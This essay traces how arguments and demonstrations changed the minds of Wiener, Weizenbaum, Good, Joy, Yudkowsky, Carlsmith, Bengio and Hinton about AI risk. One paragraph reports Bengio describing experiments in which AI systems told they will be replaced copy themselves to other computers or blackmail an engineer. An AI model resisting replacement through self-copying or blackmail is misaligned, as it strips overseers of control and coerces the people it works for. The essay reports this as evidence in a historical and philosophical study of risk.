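# Argument and Demonstration in Changes of Mind About the Dangers of Advanced AI

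## What does it mean to be converted by an argument or by a demonstration?

Concern about advanced AI is the belief that very capable machines may cause great harm or stop serving human purposes. Some people came to it through a book, a conversation or their own reasoning, in some cases decades before any machine could hold a conversation. Others came to it after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public.

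Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, encountered the concern first as an argument and later through a demonstration. He read *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, before it came out in 2019. Russell argues there that people may lose control of machines more capable than themselves if the machines' behaviour diverges from human intentions. Bengio gave the publisher a line of praise, which the bookseller IberLibro still reproduces, calling the book "Essential reading if you care about our future." Then he carried on with his research. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio recalled that he had understood the argument "intellectually" but still thought that AI research was on a good course overall and that the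 existential worries belonged to a distant future. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two it had impressed him anyway. In the months that followed, he signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than the best then available. That makes him a convert, a word used here, without praise or blame, only to mean that he moved in public from little concern to serious concern.

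ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 are large language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next word and that write by predicting one word after another. OpenAI made ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained it further to give the kind of answers they preferred. OpenAI (2022) offered ChatGPT free and warned that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023). OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth, and acknowledged that GPT-4 still made up facts and made reasoning errors. The GPT-3.5 series had finished training in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November, so the release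 mainly changed how many people could see the technology work.

### Arguments, demonstrations and testimony

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as premises that support a conclusion. The support can be complete, as in a mathematical proof, or it can just make the conclusion more probable. If a homeowner knows that roofs like hers last about thirty years and learns from the deeds that hers is twenty-nine, she has an argument that it will leak before long, even if she hasn't inspected it. An argument doesn't need a second person present, since people can argue with themselves or in a book. A change of mind is argument-driven when reasoning of this sort prompts it, with no new observation of a machine.

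The homeowner gets a demonstration when water comes through the bedroom ceiling. A demonstration-driven change of mind comes from seeing or using something that works, or from watching its effects. (Philosophy has an older use of the word, which goes back to Aristotle, for whom a scientific demonstration was itself a piece of deductive reasoning. The sense that matters for chatbots is closer to that of a salesman with a vacuum cleaner.)

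If instead a neighbour tells her that the roof won't last the winter, and she believes him, she is relying on testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the word for any case in which one person tells another something. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much testimony should count for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares a friend with a good record as a sports reporter, who passes on last night's score, with a total stranger who does the same. Believing the friend is plainly reasonable. Some philosophers hold that believing the stranger requires independent grounds for thinking him reliable, while others hold that a hearer may believe what people say until a reason for doubt turns up. The public is in an awkward version of this position with AI, because most people can establish that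 the experts are experts but cannot check their reasoning, and the experts disagree.

Changes of mind usually have more than one source. Most readers of Russell are probably persuaded partly by working through the steps of his argument and partly by testimony, because a well-known professor holds the conclusion. Someone who learns from a newspaper that a chatbot passed the bar exam is relying on testimony about a demonstration.

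Every demonstration that changes someone's mind about the future also depends on implicit reasoning. Water on the bed proves there is a leak, but concluding that the whole roof must be replaced requires further premises, such as that the tiles are old. Similarly, however vivid Bengio's experience of trying a chatbot was, he needed some argument to get from that experience to a conclusion about machines that did not exist yet.

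### Timing, danger and response

"Concerned about AI" can mean several things, and conflating them causes much confusion. The timing claim is that very capable AI will arrive within some stated period. The danger claim is that such AI, if it arrives, is likely to cause catastrophe. The response claim is that society will, or will not, react in time to prevent the harm. A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others. It also matters which harm a person fears. Bengio fears both that humans will lose control of the machines and that people will use them to build dictatorships. Existential catastrophe is narrower than either fear taken broadly. It means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

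A fluent chatbot is strong evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Before ChatGPT, Bengio estimated that it was decades to centuries away; after GPT-4, he estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. But using ChatGPT reveals very little about whether a far more capable system would turn on its makers or obey them, because a polite answer about a bug in someone's code is compatible with both outcomes.

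The reactions of Bengio's colleagues support this. He shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and all three could watch the release of ChatGPT. Hinton and Bengio grew more worried after it, according to Fortune (2026), while LeCun has said he does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. They probably differ because of what each already believed about where such fluency leads and how hard the resulting machines would be to control. Bengio's view on control became firmer through argument, when he went back and read more about AI safety.

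Some demonstrations do bear on danger. In an interview with Pomeroy and Whiting (2026), *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, Bengio described experiments in which AI systems learn that a newer system will replace them and respond by, for example, copying themselves onto other computers or blackmailing the engineer in charge. Later that year, Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, described recent cybersecurity incidents as "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Such evidence shows what systems do when their task conflicts with people's wishes, so it bears on the danger claim in a way that a system's ability to write good prose does not. It is much weaker evidence about when human-level machines will arrive. Someone who doubts that the misbehaviour of present systems carries over to much stronger ones will still want an argument.

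A demonstration can also change someone's view of the response claim, sometimes towards optimism. The forum post *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* describes a writer who had thought little of OpenAI's policy of releasing systems early to give the world longer to take the problem seriously. After ChatGPT, the policy seemed "less crazy", though the writer remained unsure whether it was better for rival companies to start catching up now or later. The release had partly provided information about people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2023 essay on changing one's mind about AI, likewise observed that some people worried about AI had become more optimistic because the world was more sympathetic to them than they had expected. So a single product launch could make someone expect powerful AI sooner and also expect society to cope with it better. Whether that person ended up more concerned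 overall depends on how large each change was.

Keeping the claims apart, instead of giving a single score for how worried he is, also helps explain Bengio's more recent statements, which otherwise look inconsistent. In January 2026 Fortune described him as strikingly more optimistic than three years earlier, when he "had no notion of how we could fix the problem". He now has a design for an AI without hidden goals and a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it. In November 2026 CBS News quoted him in a headline as saying "We're racing towards huge dangers", and presented him as worried that society is not ready. The two reports are consistent if he now thinks the technical problem is more solvable but still doubts that companies and governments will act on the solution in time.

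### Credence, conditional probability and update

Numbers help to describe how far a person has changed their mind. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so someone 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The term is standard in Bayesian epistemology, a branch of philosophy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys in *Bayesian Epistemology*. A conditional probability is the credence a person gives to one thing supposing another is true, such as how likely they think a picnic is to fail if it rains. An update is a change in credence after new evidence or new reasoning.

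Carlsmith has a worked example, from a time when GPT-6 was only a name for some future model. Suppose a person is 80% confident that GPT-6 will turn out "scary smart". If it does, she puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 50%. If it does not, she puts it at 10%. Her overall credence in catastrophe weights each case by how likely she thinks it is:

(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42

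Now GPT-6 comes out and it is scary smart, so her credence in catastrophe rises from 42% to 50%. It rises only because she has learned how capable the model is. Before the launch, she already thought a model this smart would carry a 50% chance of catastrophe, and she still thinks so. If the model had been a disappointment, her credence would have dropped to 10%.

An argument can change the other part of the calculation. Suppose that before the launch she reads a persuasive argument that smart machines are easier to control than she had thought, and she lowers her 50% to 20%. Her overall credence falls to 18% without any demonstration.

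Carlsmith's own forecasts are a real case with the same structure. In a 2021 report, he gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would arrive by 2070, and a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from it by then. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems are built, so becoming certain that they would arrive, with nothing else changed, would have raised his estimate only from 5% to 8%. Soon afterwards, he more than doubled the 5%. He had noticed it implied that he would look at machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion and feel about 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe, and he did not expect to feel anything like that sure. The thought experiment raised his estimate of how dangerous such machines would be, though none existed for him to observe.

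### What is at issue, and what people remember

Comparing the early worriers with the converts of 2023 raises the question of whether changes of mind brought about by argument or by demonstration track the evidence better. To track the evidence is to change one's mind when evidence arrives, by about the amount it warrants, and in either direction. Both kinds of change are open to doubt. People who reason without a machine to observe can go far wrong before any fact corrects them. Demonstrations do supply facts, but people may respond to the vividness of what they see even when they had every reason to expect it. Carlsmith noticed this in himself. He had believed for years that language models would improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he first played with one from the latest generation.

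The other question is what to infer from the neglect of early warnings. Bengio, who carried on with his work in 2019, is one example among many. Perhaps Russell's case was already strong enough to act on, and one of the most accomplished people in the field lost more than three years because it took ChatGPT to persuade him. Or perhaps the case for urgency depended on a claim about timing that nobody could have established in 2019, and carrying on was reasonable until ChatGPT provided evidence for that claim. The fact that people ignored a warning doesn't favour either reading, since people ignore bad warnings too.

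One difficulty with much of the evidence on individuals is that it consists of their own later accounts of what moved them. In his 2023 essay, Bengio focuses on what the models could do and how that changed his estimate of timing. He describes his concern as growing gradually over the winter and spring, though he also mentions his small grandchild. In a later talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalls January 2023, when his grandson Clarence had the same old toys and he had a new one, ChatGPT. In the 2026 interview, Pomeroy and Whiting describe the turning point as more emotional than intellectual, with the grandchild at the centre. These accounts don't contradict each other, but the emphasis has shifted, and a reader who had only the last would form a rather different idea of what changed his mind. Dates can be wrong too, and TIME had to correct a profile that placed his first public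 warning in May when it came in March. Bengio wrote in 2023 that biases were most likely still at work in his thinking.

Documents from the time are more reliable than Bengio's memory. His line of praise for Russell's book and his signature on the open letter show what he did and roughly when. The praise also gives some support to his memory that the book made an impression, but only some, because endorsements tend to be polite. These documents can't establish why he changed his mind. He credits ChatGPT, and he may be right, but he had already read Russell by then, and there is no way to find out how ChatGPT would have affected him if he hadn't.

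## What turned the early converts, from Norbert Wiener to the 2010s?

The fear that machines might take over is older than the computer. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of such ideas begins in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler saw machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and recommended giving machines up. Anyone who became worried in the twentieth century could already have read about the idea. Several people had met some version of it and dismissed it as fiction, and the puzzle is what made them reconsider. Some of them wrote down their reasons within a year or two of changing their minds, which makes their accounts better evidence than those given decades later.

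### Wiener, the bomb and the checkers program

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent part of the Second World War developing a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a scientist at an aircraft company that was working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for a government defence committee. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply.

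Scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) explained that he had abandoned this custom and refused a company's request for a paper because the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He now thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and he feared that missiles would kill foreign civilians while protecting nobody at home. His refusal was largely symbolic, since he admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere, but he added that he did not expect to publish anything more that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage.

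Wiener changed his mind almost entirely because of a demonstration, but the thing demonstrated was a bomb. His letter contains nothing about thinking machines. The change was in his view of how governments would use whatever scientists gave them, which is closer to the response claim than to any belief about computers.

In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), an excerpt from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener recalled that he had seen the potential of automatic machinery for good and evil long before Nagasaki. He had reasoned that a fast computer could act as the central nervous system of an automatic plant, with photoelectric cells or thermometers as sense organs and motors as muscles. He expected such machines to devalue routine mental work as earlier machines had devalued manual labor, until many people had nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Bynum, in *Norbert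 Wiener's Vision*, also dates this insight to the war. So the bomb probably changed whom Wiener trusted with inventions, while his concern about automation came from thinking through his own engineering.

By the end of the 1950s, Wiener had a larger fear, that people would lose control of machines that pursued the wrong purpose. In a December 1959 lecture that became *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he drew on an IBM checkers program by the engineer Arthur Samuel, whom he does not name. A simple game-playing program gives a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces lost or how freely the remaining ones can move, and picks the move with the best total. Its weights never change, so a trick that beats it once will beat it again. A learning program stops from time to time to review past games and work out which weights would have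 corresponded best to winning, then plays on with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such a machine could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it.

Wiener used the result against a popular saying, that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put into it. People took this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its maker. But a programmer who loses to his own program cannot have put the winning moves in one by one, so the saying is at best misleading. Wiener went further and concluded that these machines "escape from the completely effective control" of the man who made them. The checkers result alone is weak support for that conclusion. Samuel could no longer outplay the program, but he could turn it off at any time, and Wiener noted that it was clumsy in the endgame.

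Wiener argued that people may understand what a machine is doing too slowly to stop it in time. An operator who knows where the switch is must also know that something has gone wrong. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener therefore wrote that people had better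 be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

All this supports a claim about danger but almost none about timing. Friends of Wiener's who worked on chess programs expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make any such prediction himself. The checkers program is unlikely to have converted him, since he had been writing about automation for more than a decade. It gave him a working machine to point to and made the loss of control easier to picture than it had been in 1948.

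### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the demonstration that alarmed him. In the mid-1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a program that conversed in typed English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to do most of the talking. He chose a therapist because a therapist is one of the few people who can carry on a conversation while appearing to know almost nothing about the world.

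*The Limits of Computation*, a study of Weizenbaum and his program, describes how ELIZA produced its replies. The program scanned a sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of ranked keywords. "Everybody" outranked "I", on the theory that people who complain about everybody usually have somebody in mind, and it could trigger the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". Each keyword came with rules for taking a sentence apart and building a new one from the pieces. One rule replaced "I am" with "How long have you been" and kept whatever followed, so "I am afraid of the dentist" became "How long have you been afraid of the dentist". The rule would have worked the same way on a made-up word such as "flurble". When no rule applied, the program used a stock phrase such as "please go on", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the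 World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*.

Weizenbaum already knew that simple programs could fool people. In a 1962 article on how to make a computer appear intelligent, he proposed measuring a programmer's success by the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by how long they stayed fooled. So he expected ELIZA to create an illusion, but in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described three reactions to it that still shocked him.

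Weizenbaum was taken aback that people confided in ELIZA and that psychiatrists wanted to use it. His secretary, trying out the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could continue in private. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had until then been his friend and collaborator, promoted automated therapy. The astronomer Carl Sagan also liked the idea, and in 1975 he imagined rows of booths, like large telephone booths, where a session would cost a few dollars. Weizenbaum later called computerised psychiatry "an obscene idea". He was also taken aback by readers who thought ELIZA had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language, when he had tried to explain in his paper that no general solution was possible.

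The tendency to credit a computer with understanding it lacks is now called the "ELIZA effect". Weizenbaum made a stronger claim. He wrote that he had not realised a few minutes with a fairly simple program could bring on "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. It is unclear how well his observations support this. He had already reported in his 1966 paper on ELIZA that some users were very hard to convince that they were not dealing with a human, so he did not invent the phenomenon in hindsight. But the famous story concerns one secretary, and her wish for privacy doesn't prove that she thought the program understood her. ELIZA printed its conversations on paper, and a session may have felt to some users like writing a diary, which people also prefer to do alone.

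Weizenbaum changed his mind about people. He came to fear that they would hand over to computers the decisions that call for human judgement, in courts, clinics and wars, and would come to think of themselves as machines. By 1972, he was warning that when a computer decides, no human is responsible, and a person who objects has nobody to argue with. He granted that computers might decide some such cases correctly, but thought that people should still make the decisions. A much more capable ELIZA would therefore not have reassured him. Wiener worried about machines that people could not keep up with, but Weizenbaum had watched people trust a machine that understood nothing, and he would have had the same reason to worry if computers had never improved again.

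### I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German ciphers with Alan Turing, wrote what is probably the most quoted argument in the subject. Good traced it partly to a machine, though it reads like pure reasoning. IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, a network of artificial neurons by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. In an interview, *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), he said that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb had "provoked" him to write the argument. Hebb had proposed that learning is the strengthening of connections between brain cells that are active together.

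In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

The famous version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention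 people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition.

Once a reader accepts the definition, it is hard to deny that the machine could improve on human designs. The word "unquestionably" covers a further step, that the improvements will not peter out. Suppose the first machine improves on the best human design by one unit, its successor adds half a unit, the next adds a quarter, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before it, for ever, but the total improvement never reaches two units:

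1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

If each machine adds at least as much as the one before, there is no such ceiling. Good's definition does not determine which would happen, so the size of the explosion depends on engineering facts that nobody knew in 1965.

Good was not yet a pessimist. His paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. He also wrongly predicted that one would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Five years later, in the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he stressed both the promise and the dangers and suggested an association to deal with the dangers.

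The evidence that Good later changed his mind comes from Barrat, who visited Virginia Tech, where Good had taught, after Good's death. In 1998, Good received an award from the IEEE Computer Society and submitted an autobiographical note that nobody read out at the ceremony. His long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy. In it, Good recalls the opening line about survival, written during the Cold War, and says in the third person that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thinks that international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people are lemmings.

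The quotation depends on Barrat's reading of a single document, because the biography on the IEEE's website, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, has no such passage. Barrat is not fully reliable on dates. He puts the Perceptron evaluation in 1960, while the IEEE biography has 1958/59, which fits better with Good's 1959 report. But he says exactly where the note came from, and it quotes a remark about man building the machine "in his own image" that does appear in the introduction to the 1965 paper, so the note is probably genuine. Barrat's description of it as a U-turn is less convincing, because Good had named extermination as a possible outcome almost forty years earlier. The change was mostly in the response claim. Good no longer expected rival countries to hold back, and he didn't record what had persuaded him.

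### Conversations and books after 1998

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, dated the start of his worry to a day in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when the inventor Ray Kurzweil came over, and Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from a conference panel. Kurzweil held that technological progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, wrote that he had heard such talk before and had dismissed intelligent robots as science fiction, but now a man whose record as an inventor he respected was saying they were a near-term possibility.

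In the bar, Joy therefore changed his mind about timing, and much of what persuaded him was testimony. Technical news then strengthened his new view. Joy, who had designed microprocessors, had thought until about 1999 that Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, might end around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, in which single molecules replace etched transistors, convinced him that it could continue for another thirty years. He now expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he considered enough for what Kurzweil had in mind.

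Joy's view of the danger changed when he read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage describes a hypothetical future in which machines have become better than people at everything. People let the machines make more and more decisions because those decisions turn out better, and in time society becomes too complicated for humans to run. Turning the machines off would then amount to suicide, even though nobody surrendered power and no machine seized it. If humans do keep control, a tiny elite holds it and no longer needs everyone else's work. Readers learn only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's.

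Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane and still "saw some merit in the reasoning". This case separates argument from testimony unusually clearly, because nobody who knew who had written the passage could rely on the author's reputation, as a reader of Russell might. The reasoning also avoids Searle's objection, since people can come to depend on a machine whether or not it is conscious.

Joy began showing the passage to friends, and he flew to Los Angeles to get the reaction of Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose technical knowledge he respected more than anyone's. Hillis responded to Kurzweil's picture of humans merging with robots, saying that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That may be a fair answer to Kurzweil, but it doesn't address Kaczynski's scenario, in which people lose control by getting used to the machines.

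Joy came to fear much more than AI. He wrote that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines could all copy themselves, and that a small group with the right knowledge might release something nobody could take back. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying could at worst disable a machine or a network, but these technologies would copy themselves in the physical world.

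Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, originally wanted a superintelligent machine as soon as possible, and in 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute to create one. In autobiographical posts from 2008, he recalled believing that any sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. If so, nobody would need to give it good goals, and any delay would be a waste. He began to doubt this when he asked what such a machine would do if there were no objective morality to discover. He started to think about how to design a machine's goals, at first only as a fallback for that case, and eventually concluded that his earlier plan could have destroyed the world.

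Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger of advanced AI because he gave up a premise about the link between intelligence and goodness. No machine plays any part in his account. He gave it years later to teach his readers about errors of reasoning, so he may have made the sequence tidier than it was. He feared human extinction, which did not require hostile machines. The Singularity Institute later wrote that the more plausible danger comes from indifference, since people need scarce resources to survive and an AI may have other uses for those resources. In the same document, the institute said it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur.

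Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who gave the worked example about GPT-6, first heard of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI in 2013, at something like a picnic, from a member of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. Carlsmith laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*, but the other man did not laugh. After more conversations, Carlsmith read *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, which argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could end up controlling the future with goals quite unlike theirs. He had questions about the argument but found it strong enough to take seriously.

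But it did not feel real to him. When he thought of nuclear war he pictured charred cities, but when he thought of AI he tried to picture nano-bots, without much success. He remembers looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether he was supposed to imagine it covered in computers. Late one night at the institute, where he worked in 2017 and 2018, he asked a passer-by in the kitchen how to imagine an AI killing everyone, and the passer-by answered "whirling knives". Many of the people he met in the field were also convinced intellectually but not emotionally.

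At the time, Carlsmith treated this as a possible sign that the argument was wrong, because gut feelings can be more reliable than explicit reasoning. He trusts his gut less now, partly because it took so little to change it. He once spoke aloud to an AI somewhat smarter than Siri, and when it answered in a very human-sounding voice he felt some kind of update, although he would have predicted such a machine if asked. The newest language models of 2023 later set off what he calls a "fire alarm". So the argument had changed his stated opinion and his career years before demonstrations changed how he felt. Bengio also understood the case intellectually before a chatbot made it vivid, but Carlsmith, unlike Bengio, had already acted on it.

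### Demonstrations of something else

Wiener, Weizenbaum and Good all had some real-world evidence to draw on, although early concern about AI has a reputation as armchair work. That reputation does fit Yudkowsky, and Carlsmith up to the 2020s. Wiener learned from Hiroshima how quickly physics could become a weapon and that a government would use it. This was evidence about science and the people who direct it, and it would apply equally to a dangerous germ. Weizenbaum's ELIZA was evidence about its users. The checkers program and the Perceptron were more relevant to the dangers of AI, because both learned things that nobody had spelled out for them. Neither threatened anyone, though, since one played a board game and the other sorted simple patterns.

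No machine yet existed that was dangerous because it was capable, so these people had to rely on reasoning for that part of the case. Wiener needed his points about speed and badly chosen purposes to extend his argument from checkers to national survival, and Good had to assume that improvements would keep coming. A sceptic in 1965 could have accepted every observation either man had made and rejected the conclusion without contradicting himself.

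The arguments did not convince everyone who understood them, either. Six people who changed their minds are a poor sample for judging how persuasive the arguments were, because most readers who were unmoved did not write about it. Joy's account includes two people who heard the case and were not alarmed. Hillis was at peace with the prospect and had said he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Kurzweil had quoted Kaczynski's passage in his own book and still looked forward to the future it described.

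## What turned the converts of 2023, and how different was it?

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Douglas Hofstadter had each spent decades studying how a machine might think. Long before ChatGPT, all three believed that one eventually could, but they thought it was a long way off. In 2023 each said publicly that he had been wrong about the timing and that he was frightened.

### Bengio and the missing ingredient

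After reading Russell in 2019, Bengio carried on as before, for reasons he later set out and argued against. He recalled that the systems in his laboratory were so much less competent than people that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI well before it became dangerous. He also thought that because human-level AI was decades to centuries away, it would probably work quite differently from current systems, so nobody could yet design safety measures for it. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, an imaginary sceptic asks whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, and Bengio replies that he used to think exactly like this.

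These are reasons to deal with Russell's argument later rather than objections to it, and none of them holds if human-level AI is near.

Bengio also thought neural networks lacked slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call system 2 to distinguish it from quick, intuitive thinking, or system 1. He had spent years trying to add it. The failures he found in ChatGPT at first seemed to confirm that such programs still lacked system 2, but he soon decided that the best systems had more or less mastered language and could usually pass for human in conversation, which he had not expected at all. With GPT-4 he saw progress on deliberate reasoning too. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had not changed the basic design and had mostly used more computing power and longer training or better data. That was evidence against several papers, some of them his own, which had argued that an ingredient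 was missing.

Unlike most users of ChatGPT, he also knew of a new training method that might close the remaining gap, because he had been working on it for more than two years. He took ChatGPT as a measure of progress so far and his own project as a hint that little work remained, so he cut his estimate to 5 to 20 years. By his account, he then began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

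His FAQ includes a formula that helps explain why a change in timing could matter so much to him. It multiplies the probabilities of four statements:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

A is the claim that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford. B is the claim that someone will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic aim, and C that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. The middle bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. D is the claim that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

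Bengio leaves readers to supply the probabilities. Suppose someone puts B at 50%, C at 30% and D at 60%. The middle bracket is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65, and the last is 0.4. If she puts A at only 5%, the risk is 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.4, or 1.3%. If a chatbot leads her to raise A to 50%, the risk rises tenfold to 13%, although her views on danger and defences haven't changed. Carlsmith's 2021 forecast could not have risen tenfold in this way, because he already thought the machines more likely than not to arrive.

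Bengio's view of the danger also changed, and not only through reading. He saw that clever prompting or a cheap extra round of training could turn an innocuous chatbot into a tool for someone malicious, and that AutoGPT, a program built around a language model, could make the model pursue goals on the internet. In a conversation with WNYC Studios about the open letter he had signed, he named disruption of democracies as the short-term risk and loss of control as the later one. The chatbots were decent evidence for the risk to democracies, but he still relied on argument for the risk of losing control.

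### Hinton and the two kinds of computer

Geoffrey Hinton gave up the belief that brains were better than the programs he was building. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had held it for 49 of his 50 years in the field. He knew that some people expected AI to wipe out humanity, but he had "kind of ignored" the idea. His earlier worries were about people using the technology for autonomous weapons and fake news.

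When Lazarus asked what had changed, Hinton named PaLM, a large language model at Google, where he worked until that spring. He was shocked that it could explain why a joke was funny. To explain a new joke, a program has to work out what the listener expected and how the punchline defeats that expectation, which it cannot simply look up.

But PaLM can't fully explain Hinton's change of mind. Google announced the model, including its joke explanations, in April 2022. In the autumn of 2023, Hinton said in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* that he had still believed in the superiority of brains "last year". He traced his change of mind to his own project to make AI use less energy. A brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb, while ChatGPT used, by one estimate, enough electricity for 30,000 homes. Hinton therefore designed a system that learned more as a brain does. It used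 less power, but the more it resembled a brain, the worse it performed.

He turned this failure into a general argument, which he presented in a lecture at Cambridge in May 2023. *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, includes his summary. Ordinary computers are digital. Manufacturers build the chips so precisely that two of them running the same program do exactly the same thing, which takes a lot of power but keeps the program separate from the machine. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the knowledge, and when a machine breaks, another can run the same network.

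An analog computer calculates directly with physical quantities such as voltages. It needs very little power because it doesn't have to be exact. A network running on one can learn to exploit the quirks of its particular hardware, but its weights are then useless on any other. Hinton calls this mortal computation, since the knowledge dies with the hardware, and he thinks brains are limited to it. People can pass on what they know only if a pupil learns to imitate their outputs. Hinton's example, in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, is teaching someone quantum mechanics, which is long and painful for both teacher and pupil.

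Digital copies of a network can share what they learn much faster than people can. Suppose a thousand copies each read different books. Each copy works out how its weights should change, and then all the copies apply the average of those changes, so every copy learns something from every book. Bengio, who cites Hinton's lecture, adds that human speech carries about 39 bits a second. Hinton estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion connections (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). Reading a trillion weights aloud at the speed of speech, with 16 bits per weight, would take about 13,000 years. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because a single sentence can teach a lot to a listener who already knows most of what it depends on.

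Hinton's last premise was that backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight in a digital network should change, handles very large networks much better than any method yet found for analog hardware. He concluded that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

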